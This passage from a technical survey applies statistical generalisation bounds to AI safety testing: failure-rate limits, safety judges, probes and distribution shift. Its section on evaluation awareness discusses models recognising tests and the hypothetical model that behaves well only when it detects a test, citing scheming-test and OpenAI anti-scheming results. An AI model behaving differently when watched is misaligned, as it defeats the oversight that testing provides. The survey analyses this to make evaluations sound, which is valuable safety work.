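Overparameterisation is the stronger part of the case. These bounds can separate a network trained on true labels from one trained on random labels, which bounds based on the capacity of the whole class can't do. A description that reproduces n coin-toss labels needs at least n bits on average, whatever the prior. The allowance is then at least about 59 percentage points, which is more than the 50% risk of guessing. Lotfi and colleagues give direct evidence that patterns compress better than noise. They trained GPT-2 models on number sequences generated by short programs and on random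 sequences, then rounded the weights more and more coarsely. Accuracy fell much faster on the random sequences than on the generated ones.

Benign overfitting is harder to explain with these bounds. In the two clusters of 10,000 mangoes, the kernel machine fitted 100 wrong labels and still had the lowest possible risk, 1%. There are about e^557 ways to choose 100 mangoes out of 10,000. If all are equally likely, a model that reproduces the wrong labels has an average charge of at least 557 under any prior, because these models' weights can't add up to more than 1. The square-root bound is then at least 16.7%. The version for models without training errors, which divides the charge by n, gives 5.6%. A simple rule that follows the clusters and gets the 100 mangoes wrong could have a prior weight of ¼ and a bound of 2.5%.

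So the bound for the exact fit isn't vacuous, which is an advance on VC dimension. But the bound is looser to allow for possible harm from the memorised noise, so it doesn't explain why the noise does no harm. Wilson points out that, for networks and Gaussian processes on CIFAR-10, a quantity closely related to PAC-Bayes bounds gets worse as the share of wrong labels rises, just as the test error does. This is evidence about the trend, but it doesn't show how much of the memorised noise affects new predictions.

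Sterkenburg and colleagues object to using simplicity to explain generalisation. The classical theorems link generalisation to the capacity of a class without assuming that the world is simple. The newer accounts start from a property of an individual model, such as a small norm or a short description, and call it simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no comparable theorem links such a property to generalisation, so calling it simplicity leaves an assumption about the data unstated.

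Description length, for example, depends on the code. One analyst may give short strings to straight boundaries in the mango square, and another may give them to a set of irregular patchworks. Both bounds are valid. If a straight line separates good mangoes from bad ones, only the first analyst is likely to find a model with a short string and a low training error, and so a low bound. The second analyst would get the low bound if one of the patchworks happened to be right.

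Wilson answers the point about codes with a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity. Changing from one general-purpose programming language to another lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of a translator, typically some kilobytes. With a million examples, one extra kilobyte alone gives an allowance of about 5 percentage points, as much as many of the models worth certifying do, but with a trillion tokens it is negligible. However, a language whose built-in commands include the irregular patchworks might need a very long translator, so the theorem doesn't remove the need to choose a reasonable language.

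The countable-hypothesis bound is a theorem about individual models, which seems to contradict Sterkenburg and colleagues. They reply that it is essentially structural risk minimisation with weights based on description length, and that compression bounds are tight only when models that fit the data are also compressible under the prior. Both sides can be right. Once an analyst has fixed a prior, trained a network and computed a bound of 10%, the guarantee needs only the usual assumption about how the sample was drawn, not an assumption that the world is simple. Predicting before training that the bound will be low does require an assumption about the data.

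A low bound therefore partly explains why a particular model succeeds. The model is accurate on the sample and has a short description, a combination that rarely occurs by chance. The bound doesn't explain why real images and texts allow such models, or why training finds them. For most of the networks above, the explanation also applies only to a compressed network, while the success to be explained is that of the original. In the document-level study, the two differed by about 6 bits per token.

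Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several ways to fill the gap. One is to assume that the world is simple, which they find too general to explain much. Another is to suppose that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in the data. A third is to study one domain at a time. Robert Batterman and James Woodward, for instance, argue that natural images share particular statistical correlations that deep networks are well suited to find. Damien Teney and colleagues report that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks suits image classification but not some other tasks, such as learning from tables. If they are right, a prior that gives tight bounds for images may give loose ones for other kinds of data.

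### The argument over singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory also measures how much prior probability lies near a good model, but it works with regions of weight space. In most networks, many settings of the weights produce the same function, so the settings with the lowest loss form curves and surfaces instead of isolated points.

Suppose a model has two weights, each with a uniform prior between 0 and 1, and the excess loss is w₁² + w₂². The excess loss is below 0.0001 inside a quarter-disc of radius 0.01, which has a prior probability of about 0.00008. If the excess loss is w₁²w₂² instead, it is below 0.0001 whenever the product of the weights is below 0.01, which has a prior probability of 0.056. The PAC-Bayes complexity terms, which are the natural logs of the inverse prior probabilities, would be 9.5 for the first region and 2.9 for the second.

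As the threshold ε shrinks, the probability of the region falls like ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors, where λ is the learning coefficient. It is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second. For a regular model with d weights, λ is d/2, and for a singular model it can be much smaller. A Bayesian learner averages its predictions over all settings of the weights in proportion to their posterior probability. If some setting matches the true distribution, the learner's expected excess log-loss is approximately λ/n for large n, which is an estimate rather than an upper bound.

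The theory also describes how the preferred solution changes with more data. A Bayesian learner compares regions of weight space by

nL + λ ln n,

where L is the lowest loss in the region, and it favours the region with the smaller total. If one region has a loss 0.001 higher than another but a λ of 10 instead of 50, the learner prefers it until n reaches about 527,000. Proponents see this as an answer to the generalisation puzzle that lies between whole classes and individual models. The learner makes the trade between fit and complexity automatically, without anyone adding a penalty.

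Skalse defends the classical account against this claim. A flexible learner can beat the worst-case capacity bounds when the functions it favours suit the problems it is given, so explaining generalisation means explaining this match. In his 2023 criticism of singular learning theory, he argued that the theory doesn't explain it. A small λ means that a large region of weight space gives nearly the same function, but that function may be wrong for the task. One could design a network in which the largest regions give strange functions, and a Bayesian learner would favour those functions until the data ruled them out.

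This resembles Sterkenburg and colleagues' objection to short descriptions, with the parametrisation in place of the code. Some proponents of singular learning theory accept that two questions remain open: why natural data lead to highly singular solutions, and how far results about Bayesian learners apply to networks trained by gradient descent. On the second question, Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fitted its training data. The network generalised about as well as one trained by stochastic gradient descent. This supports the idea that good solutions occupy most of the low-loss volume, at least where random search was feasible, but it doesn't explain why the functions in that volume suit the data.

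## What a safety evaluation can conclude from a sample

A safety evaluation usually tests a finished model on fresh cases, so a held-out bound applies without any measure of the model's capacity. But serious failures can be so rare that a sample of practical size contains none.

### Zero failures in 10,000 trials

Suppose a tester draws n prompts at random from those that users send, runs the model once on each, and counts x harmful answers. If the failure rate is p, the count follows a binomial distribution. In 1934 Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson used this to derive an exact confidence interval. Its upper limit is the value of p at which a count of x or fewer has probability δ:

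Σ_{k≤x} C(n,k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = δ.

If no failures are observed (x = 0), the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/n). With 10,000 trials and δ = 0.05, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. A model failing at that rate would give about 3,000 harmful answers to ten million prompts. Lowering the limit to one failure in ten million uses would take about 30 million trials without a failure.

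A few failures raise the limit only moderately, to 4.7 in 10,000 after one failure and 10.5 in 10,000 after five. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which splits δ between an upper and a lower limit. It gives an upper limit of 3.7 in 10,000 for zero failures in 10,000.

The trials must be independent. If the tester draws only 100 prompts and runs each 100 times, zero failures in the 10,000 answers limits the failure rate only to about 3%. The model might always fail on 3% of prompts, and a sample of 100 prompts would miss all of them about 5% of the time. The limit also covers only the failures that the grader detects. If the grader misses half of them, the limit from 10,000 independent trials rises from 3 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000.

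A tester who checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good needs a further correction. The simplest method is to fix the checks in advance and divide δ among them. With five planned checks, a run of 8,000 trials without a failure gives a limit of 5.8 in 10,000, compared with 3.7 for a single check at that point. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, proposes a formula that is meant to hold at every sample size at once. As printed, it assigns failure probabilities of δ/2, δ/4, δ/6, δ/8 and so on to the sample sizes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The first four probabilities already add up to more than δ, so the union bound doesn't support the formula, and planned checks are safer.

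### Estimating rarer failures

Language models choose each token at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one later. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave five models 313 undisguised harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and sampled 10,000 answers to each. A separate model graded the answers. The table compares these results with those from a single answer built by always taking the most probable token.

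| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is sensitive to grading errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even for a perfectly safe model. The much lower figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest that the grader usually made fewer errors than that, but the column still depends on the grader's accuracy as well as the models' behaviour.

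Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They build an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations, the numbers that its layers compute for an input. The vector is the difference between the average activations on unsafe and safe examples. They sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it:

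estimate = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities of the answer under the original and the unsafe version.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version does so half the time, with each harmful answer 5,000 times as likely as before. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful, and each gets a weight of 1/5,000. The estimated rate for the original model is (250 × 1/5,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, a tester would see no harmful answers 95% of the time.

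In the experiments, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to get the same results. The method requires access to the model's activations and probabilities, and the unsafe version must be able to produce every answer that the original can. The estimate is then correct on average, but it can be too low in most runs. If half of the original's harmful answers are of a kind the unsafe version almost never gives, a typical run misses them and reports half the true rate. The method therefore doesn't provide an upper limit like Clopper and Pearson's.

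Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict from a small test the highest elicitation probability in a large deployment. A prompt's elicitation probability is the probability that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They measure this for each test prompt, then extrapolate from the largest values to the maximum expected over more prompts.

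The forecast assumes that the logarithm of the largest elicitation probability shrinks in magnitude as a power of the number of prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts succeeds once in 10⁶ tries and the worst of 1,000 once in 10⁴. Ten times as many prompts reduced the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. Each further tenfold increase would reduce it by another third, to 2.67 for 10,000 prompts (about 1 in 460) and 1.78 for 100,000 (about 1 in 60). Jones and colleagues fit this relationship to the ten highest values in the test. Extreme value theory, which studies the largest members of random samples, predicts it for many distributions, but not all.

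Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fits a curve to all the test prompts was too low 72% of the time. For most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful text or keyword, which takes less compute than sampling full answers but is a less direct measure of the risk.

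The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and that the test shows how the tail behaves. If one prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that always triggers the behaviour, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 2% chance of including it. The other prompts may give no sign of it, in which case the forecast would be far too low. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

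Nazeri and colleagues give a guarantee in the other direction, a lower limit on the probability that a given prompt leads to a harmful answer. All possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds a token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. A search explores the branches that look most likely to become harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. This sum can't exceed the true probability, because it leaves out any harmful answers the search misses. The limit holds with certainty, so it needs no δ, and a longer search can only raise it.

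With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers to the test prompts. Its lower limits on the rate of harmful answers were therefore zero, and its upper limits ranged from 3.8% to 28%. The tree search gave lower limits of up to 1.3 in a million. At that rate, ten million answers to the same prompt would include at least 13 harmful ones on average. In several of the experiments, "harmful" meant only that the answer contained a word from a short list, so these numbers are more useful for demonstrating the method than for measuring danger. A lower limit can show that a model isn't safe enough, but it can't show that a model is safe enough, because the true rate of harmful answers could be higher.

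Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, instead predict how many answers a model can give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. They train a model to make this prediction and then calibrate it on separate prompts. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the prediction is no higher than the true number for at least a share

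1 − α − √( (2γ² + 5) ln(1/δ) / m )

of new prompts, where α is the intended error rate and m is the number of calibration prompts. The tester decides at random how many answers to sample for each calibration prompt. The largest weight, γ, is 1 divided by the lowest probability that this number reaches the predicted one. With 10,000 prompts, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed share is 85% if γ is 1 and 65% if γ is 10.

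The prompts must be independent draws, but successive answers to the same prompt may depend on each other, which ordinary binomial limits don't allow. The guarantee is for the average prompt, so the prompts for which the prediction is too high may be the most dangerous ones. The guarantee also can't replace long testing, because if γ is 10, predicting 1,000 safe answers requires an average budget of at least 100 samples per calibration prompt.

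### Reusing a benchmark

Developers often run the same benchmark on successive versions of a model, so the version they release is no longer independent of the test cases. If they choose the best of 1,000 finished versions and it has zero failures on 10,000 cases, the union bound limits its failure rate to 9.9 in 10,000, instead of 3 in 10,000 for a single version.

The correction is larger if each score influences the next version, because the class must include every version that the developers could have reached. A benchmark of 10,000 cases has 10,001 possible scores, so after 20 rounds the scores alone could have led to 10,001²⁰ different final versions. If the final version has no failures on the benchmark, the upper bound on its failure rate is then about 1.9%. If the developers learn only whether each version passed or failed, there are at most 2²⁰ possible final versions, and the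 bound falls to 0.17%. Thresholdout, the algorithm described earlier for protecting held-out data, also works by restricting what each answer reveals.

This calculation assumes that the developers see only the scores. If they also see the prompts on which the model failed and train on them, the model can learn the correct response to each benchmark prompt without becoming safer elsewhere. A perfect score then gives no useful limit on the failure rate for other prompts, as with the memorised list of mangoes. The same can happen by accident if the training text contains the benchmark and its answers.

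If the evaluation data influenced the model, collecting new cases solves the problem. Without new cases, the tester needs a training-set bound, which would be vacuous for an entire language model. A model with a billion weights takes two billion bits to describe, even at 2 bits per weight. With 10,000 cases and no failures, a description of only 10,000 bits already raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 50%. The bound can be useful only if the changes the evaluation data made to the model take very few bits to describe.

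### Certificates for safety judges

Many developers use a second language model, known as a judge or guardrail, to decide whether an answer is safe. The judge can block answers in deployment or grade them in an evaluation. Developers often adapt an existing judge to their own definition of harm, but they may have few labelled examples for this. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, use the same examples to adapt a judge and to bound its error.

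They keep the original judge's weights fixed and train only a small addition, the adaptor. The original judge counts as part of the decoder, so the bound charges only for the bits in the compressed adaptor. If the adaptor and the code for its length take C bits in total, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every adapted judge satisfies

kl(R̂, R) ≤ ( C ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ) ) / n,

where kl is the measure of the gap between two error rates used in the PAC-Bayes proof. For C = 100, a training error of 16% and 300,567 examples, the bound is about 16.8%. With a training error of 15% and only 792 examples, it is about 34%.

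Standard adaptors take far more than 100 bits. LoRA, the most common kind, adds the product of two thin trained matrices to each weight matrix, and on the largest benchmark its compressed files took 0.8 million to 28 million bits. Lamb and colleagues therefore developed LoRA-GT, which trains between one and four numbers per layer and combines them with fixed random matrices. For a judge with 32 layers, one number per layer at 2 bits takes 64 bits. A separate 16-bit scale for each layer would add 512 bits, so LoRA-GT uses one scale for all of them, which brings the total to 80 bits. The random seed and a few other details add a little more.

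Lamb and colleagues tested five judges (Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion weights, and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion) on four benchmarks of labelled prompts or answers. They measured the errors on separate test cases after compression, and the certificates hold with 95% confidence. The table gives the range over the five judges.

| Benchmark | Training examples | Error with LoRA | Error with LoRA-GT | Certificate for LoRA-GT |
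|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

Every certificate for standard LoRA was vacuous, even on BeaverTails. Lamb and colleagues also certified the Brier score, the average squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the true label. For LoRA-GT on BeaverTails, these certificates ranged from 0.129 to 0.160. A judge that always gave a probability of 50% would score 0.25.

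The size of the original judge mattered less than the size of the adaptor. On BeaverTails the certificate was 17.4% for the smallest Qwen3Guard and 16.9% for the largest. The best amount of compression depended on the amount of data. On the two small benchmarks, rounding to 2 bits usually gave the lowest bound. On the two large ones, 4 bits was better on average, because the accuracy lost by rounding to 2 bits raised the bound more than the saved bits lowered it.

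Lamb and colleagues found that shorter descriptions went with tighter certificates in almost every case. But the certificate is calculated from the description length, so this doesn't show that shorter adaptors generalise better. The LoRA judges had by far the longest descriptions and made fewer errors on the test cases.

Held-out data give better guarantees here if enough are available. With the 33,396 test cases in BeaverTails, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of about 15% on the error of the LoRA judges, even after correcting for the choice of the best of six settings on those cases. This bound is lower than any of the LoRA-GT certificates and applies to more accurate judges. On Egida, the same calculation with only 196 test cases gives 20–22%, compared with certificates of at least 36%.

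Those test cases were additional to the training data, so Lamb and colleagues also compared the methods on a fixed supply of examples. They held out between 0.1% and 50% of the training set and calculated an ordinary held-out bound. The training-set certificate was better when they held out very little, by up to 27 points on Egida. The held-out bound became better at about 10% on Egida and OpenAI Moderation and at about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two stayed within 3 points of each other. On Egida, 10% is only about 80 examples. Training-set certificates are most useful when a developer can't hold out even that many, or wants a guarantee for a judge already trained on all the data.

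The certificates also assume that the examples are independent and that the original judge never trained on them. Lamb and colleagues write that they aren't aware of any overlap between the examples and the judge's training data. If many examples share a prompt, the effective sample size is smaller than n.

The theorem's guarantee covers the judge, not the model whose answers it checks. A judge with an error rate of 16.9% on a benchmark where harmful answers are common might miss every harmful answer from a model that gives one harmful answer in 10,000. Those misses would add only 0.01 percentage points to the judge's error rate on that model's answers. To bound the share of harmful answers that the judge misses, a tester needs a sample of harmful answers.

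A certified judge can support a limit on the model's failure rate, but a weak one. A harmful answer is either one that the judge flags or one that it gets wrong, so

P(harmful) ≤ P(flagged) + P(judge wrong).

If the judge flags none of 10,000 answers and its error rate is at most 16.9%, the model's failure rate is at most about 17%, with 90% confidence for the two bounds together. For the bound on the failure rate to reach 3 in 10,000, the judge's error rate would have to be far below that. The certificate must also come from answers by the same model to the same kind of prompts. The BeaverTails answers came from Alpaca-7B, so the certificates above don't apply to another model.

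### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier that takes a network's activations as input. A tester might train one on the activations in a middle layer to detect deceptive or harmful answers. Training the probe doesn't change the network, so if the network was finished before the tester drew the labelled examples, its activations are a fixed feature map. The classical margin theorem then applies to the probe without the difficulties of deep networks, however the network learned its features.

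Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations, rescaled so that every input has length 1, and the tester has 10,000 labelled examples. The VC bound for flat boundaries in this space is vacuous. If 5% of the examples have a margin below 0.2, a value fixed in advance, the margin bound for a probe whose weight vector has length 1 is

5% + 2/(0.2 × √10,000) + 1.2% = 16.2%.

If the tester tries all 32 layers of a network and keeps the best probe, the last term rises only from 1.2 to 1.8 points, because the tester can list the layers beforehand.

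The theorem is much weaker with few examples. Nazeri and colleagues guide their search with a direction that resembles a simple probe. It is the difference between the average activations for 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers. For these 128 examples, the complexity term is at least 18 points, even if every example has the largest possible margin, 1. This weakness doesn't affect their lower limits, because a poor direction only makes the search less efficient.

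For a probe too, fresh data usually give a tighter upper bound on the error rate than the margin theorem does. If a probe makes 10 errors on 500 examples not used to train it, the exact binomial upper bound on its error rate is about 3.4%. The margin theorem is mainly useful when the tester needs all the labelled examples for training.

The theorem doesn't apply if developers fine-tuned the network on the same labelled examples, because the features then depend on the labels, as they did for the kernel built from the memorised list. A held-out bound computed on fresh cases would still be valid.

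## When deployment differs from the test

A held-out bound limits a model's risk only on the distribution D that the test cases came from. When users send the model inputs from a different distribution D′, the relevant risk is R′(h), the risk on D′, and none of the bounds so far limits it.

The proofs of these bounds generally use the i.i.d. assumption. Hoeffding's inequality and the binomial limits assume that the model errs on each example with probability R(h), not R′(h). In the VC and Rademacher proofs, the ghost sample also comes from D. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds need the assumption too, because they start from an inequality for a fixed model. The token-level bounds for language models don't require independence, but they cover only new tokens drawn after the same contexts. With all these bounds, more data improves the estimate of R(h) but gives no information about R′(h).

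### Adding the distance between the distributions

The total variation distance between D and D′, TV(D, D′), is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. One such event is that the model gets a case wrong. For any loss between 0 and 1, therefore,

R′(h) ≤ R(h) + TV(D, D′).

Suppose 99% of deployment inputs come from D and 1% are of a kind that never occurs in D, such as requests in a language nobody tested. The distance between D and the deployment distribution is then 0.01. Zero failures in 10,000 tests put an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate on D, so the limit in deployment is about 1.03%. Over ten million uses, that limit allows about 103,000 failures instead of 3,000. Further tests from D can't bring it below 1%, because a model that always fails in the untested language could still pass them all.

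A tester who knows about the gap can close it with few extra tests. Suppose 300 tests in the new language also produce no failures. With δ = 0.05 split between the two groups, the failure rate is at most 0.037% on the old inputs and 1.2% on the new ones. The average of these limits, weighted by each group's share of deployment, is 0.05%.

The distance is usually unknown. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) point out in *A theory of learning from different domains* that it can't be estimated accurately from finite samples for arbitrary distributions. The distance also includes differences that don't affect the models in question.

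### The domain-adaptation bound

Ben-David and colleagues replace total variation with a distance that depends on the class H of classifiers. It considers only events of the form "h and g disagree", where h and g are two members of H. The divergence is the largest difference between the probabilities of such an event under D and D′. (The paper defines its divergence as twice this number and then halves it in the bound.) For two labels and every h in H,

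R′(h) ≤ R(h) + divergence + λ,

where λ is the lowest value of R(g) + R′(g) that any single classifier g in H achieves.

The proof uses that best joint classifier g as a surrogate for h. By the same inequality that Bazinet and colleagues use, R′(h) is at most R′(g) plus the rate at which h and g disagree on D′. This disagreement rate exceeds the disagreement rate on D by at most the divergence, and the disagreement rate on D is at most R(h) + R(g).

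The joint error λ covers changes in the labels. Suppose a second market sells the same mix of mangoes, but its customers want hard green fruit for pickling, so every label is reversed. The divergence is zero, but each classifier's risks in the two markets add up to 1, so λ is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Estimating λ requires labelled examples from deployment, and without them the analyst has to assume it is small.

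The analyst can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell test inputs from deployment inputs, using equal numbers of each. If the best classifier of the relevant kind has an error rate of e, the estimated divergence is 1 − 2e. An error rate of 50%, which is no better than guessing, gives a divergence of zero. An error rate of 45% adds 10 percentage points to the bound, and perfect separation adds 100.

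With m inputs from each source, the theorem also adds a sampling term,

4√( (2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ),

where d is the VC dimension of H. For straight lines in the mango square and δ = 0.05, this is 32 points with 10,000 inputs from each market and 3.8 points with a million. For a deep network with a VC dimension in the millions, it is vacuous at those sample sizes.

Finding the classifier that best separates the two distributions is computationally intractable for most hypothesis classes, so Ben-David and colleagues approximate it. A poor approximation makes the divergence look too small, so failing to find an accurate separator doesn't show that the distributions are close, though finding one is good evidence that they are far apart.

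### Models that can tell tests from real use

A language model that can recognise when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, can act as the classifier that separates tests from real conversations. If any detector flags a share a of tests and a share b of real conversations, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least a − b.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured these shares at OpenAI. GPT-5.2 produced all the transcripts, and separate calls to the same model classified each as a test or real traffic. Other monitors searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested and for reasoning about the oversight process. The table compares real ChatGPT conversations, simulated deployment (real conversations in which the model writes a new final response),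 tests for scheming, and the coding benchmark SWE-Bench.

| Measure | Real use | Simulated deployment | Scheming tests | SWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies it as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 29.1% |

For the scheming tests, the distance is at least 99.99 − 5.38 = 94.6 points. Even if the model passed every test, the total variation bound on its deployment risk would be at least 94.6%.

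The bound has to be that high because it allows for a model that behaves well whenever the detector would flag the conversation and badly otherwise. Such a model would fail about once in 10,000 scheming tests and in about 95% of real conversations. The measurements don't show that GPT-5.2 behaves like this. Its detector relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py, and a model can pick up these cues without acting on them.

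Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, tested 12 models as judges on 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use. Each judge answered up to five questions per transcript, chosen to suit that judge, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The judges ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In 2025, Joe Needham and others reported values up to 0.83 on an older collection.

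If a detector's two flag rates never differ by more than t, its AUROC is at most 1 − (1 − t)²/2. An AUROC of A therefore implies a distance of at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)). Ignoring sampling error, the AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89 imply minimum distances of 31 to 53 percentage points.

These figures have several weaknesses. The real transcripts came from several models and from public sources, which may not resemble any company's traffic. In a separate experiment, differences between the models that wrote the real transcripts accounted for 11% of the variance in the scores, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. Judges may therefore be partly recognising which model wrote a transcript. Asking about tests may also make a judge more likely to see them, and a judge that hid its ability would score too low.

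Linear probes can check whether a model distinguishes tests from deployment without asking it. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found that models' activations differ between the two, although nobody trained the models to tell them apart. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model it examined. Its test set contrasted 100 real chats with 100 prompts from a single honesty benchmark, so the probe may have learned to recognise that benchmark rather than tests in general. This doesn't matter for the bound, because any detectable difference between test and deployment adds to the distance.

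The evidence so far suggests that awareness of being tested has small effects on a model's behaviour. Anthropic writes that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested much more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on what it does. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6, it reported modest increases in some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*). The model may use the thought "this could be a test" to spot misuse in general, in which case suppressing it would remove a safeguard that also works in real use.

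Evaluation awareness can also make it hard to tell whether safety training has worked. OpenAI trained its o3 model to reason about a specification against scheming, and covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests. OpenAI cautions that the model's growing ability to recognise tests may have affected the result. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which collaborated with OpenAI on this work, says in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that some of the alignment training at least doubled evaluation awareness. Evaluation awareness also rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late checkpoint of a different reinforcement-learning run.

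### Rules that agree on every training case

Suppose the buyer's mangoes turn brown exactly as they soften, so that the bad ones all lie at (0.2, 0.2) and the good ones at (0.8, 0.8). The rules "good if softer than 0.5" and "good if browner than 0.5" agree on every mango's label and have the same margin of 0.3. Both are straight lines, so they belong to the same class and have the same capacity. If another market sells a variety that stays green when ripe, the colour rule gets every ripe one wrong, but the buyer could not have learned this from the sample.

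Maximising the margin doesn't solve the problem. The maximum-margin line gives colour and softness equal weight and has a margin of 0.42, but a soft green mango at (0.2, 0.8) lies on it.

Two models that agree on every case D can produce have the same risk under D, and no amount of data from D can distinguish them. A bound based on the size of the weights may give them different values, but both values are upper bounds on the same risk, R(h).

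Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. Lauro Langosco and others demonstrated it in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. If the agent had completed 10,000 new levels with the coin in its usual place and never failed, that would have put an upper bound of 0.03% on its failure rate on such levels, but not on levels where the coin had moved.

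Moving the coin immediately distinguishes the two goals, but the tester has to think of doing it. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a tool for proving inequalities passes its held-out examples because they reuse the standard forms and substitutions of the training examples. Evaluation awareness creates a harder case, because "behave well" and "behave well when this looks like a test" lead to the same behaviour in every test that the model recognises. Only tests it doesn't recognise can distinguish them.

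### Inputs chosen by an adversary

If one prompt in ten million produces a harmful answer, the average risk is tiny. But an attacker who finds that prompt can send it every time. The relevant quantity is then the highest loss over the inputs the attacker could use, and a low average risk doesn't bound it.

For small changes to an input, a margin does give a certificate. Suppose the network's list of scores never moves by more than L times the distance between two inputs. The difference between any two scores then changes by at most √2·L times that distance. If the margin on an input is m, no change shorter than

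m / (√2·L)

can alter the prediction. This holds for each input separately and requires no assumption about how anyone chose the change.

The product of the spectral norms is a valid L for a ReLU network, but it can be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. In the eight-layer example from the discussion of margin bounds, the product was 256 and the true constant was 16. With a margin of 5, the true constant certifies input changes of length up to 0.22. On a 28-by-28-pixel image with brightness from 0 to 1, that covers a shift of two grey levels (out of 256) in every pixel. The product certifies changes only up to 0.014, which is less than a shift of one grey level in every pixel.

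For kernel machines, the RKHS norm plays the same role. If a function has norm 2 and gives a mango a score of 1, it gives the same label to every mango within a distance of 0.5 in feature space. For a kernel with K(x,x) = 1, those are the mangoes whose similarity to the first is above 0.875.

A tester can combine these certificates with a held-out bound by setting a limit on the size of an attacker's changes, then counting the test inputs that the model gets wrong or whose certified distance is shorter than that limit. If 800 of 10,000 test inputs meet either condition, then with 95% confidence the model will get at most 9.2% of new inputs from D wrong, even if an attacker changes them within the limit. The original inputs must still be i.i.d., though the attacker's changes need not be, and the limit must be small enough that no change within it alters the correct label.

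The certificate covers only the attacks it was designed for. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that a robustness guarantee may rely on a threat model that need not hold under natural distribution shift. Dimmer lighting can change every pixel by far more than two grey levels, and someone attacking a language model can rewrite the whole prompt.

### When test results carry over

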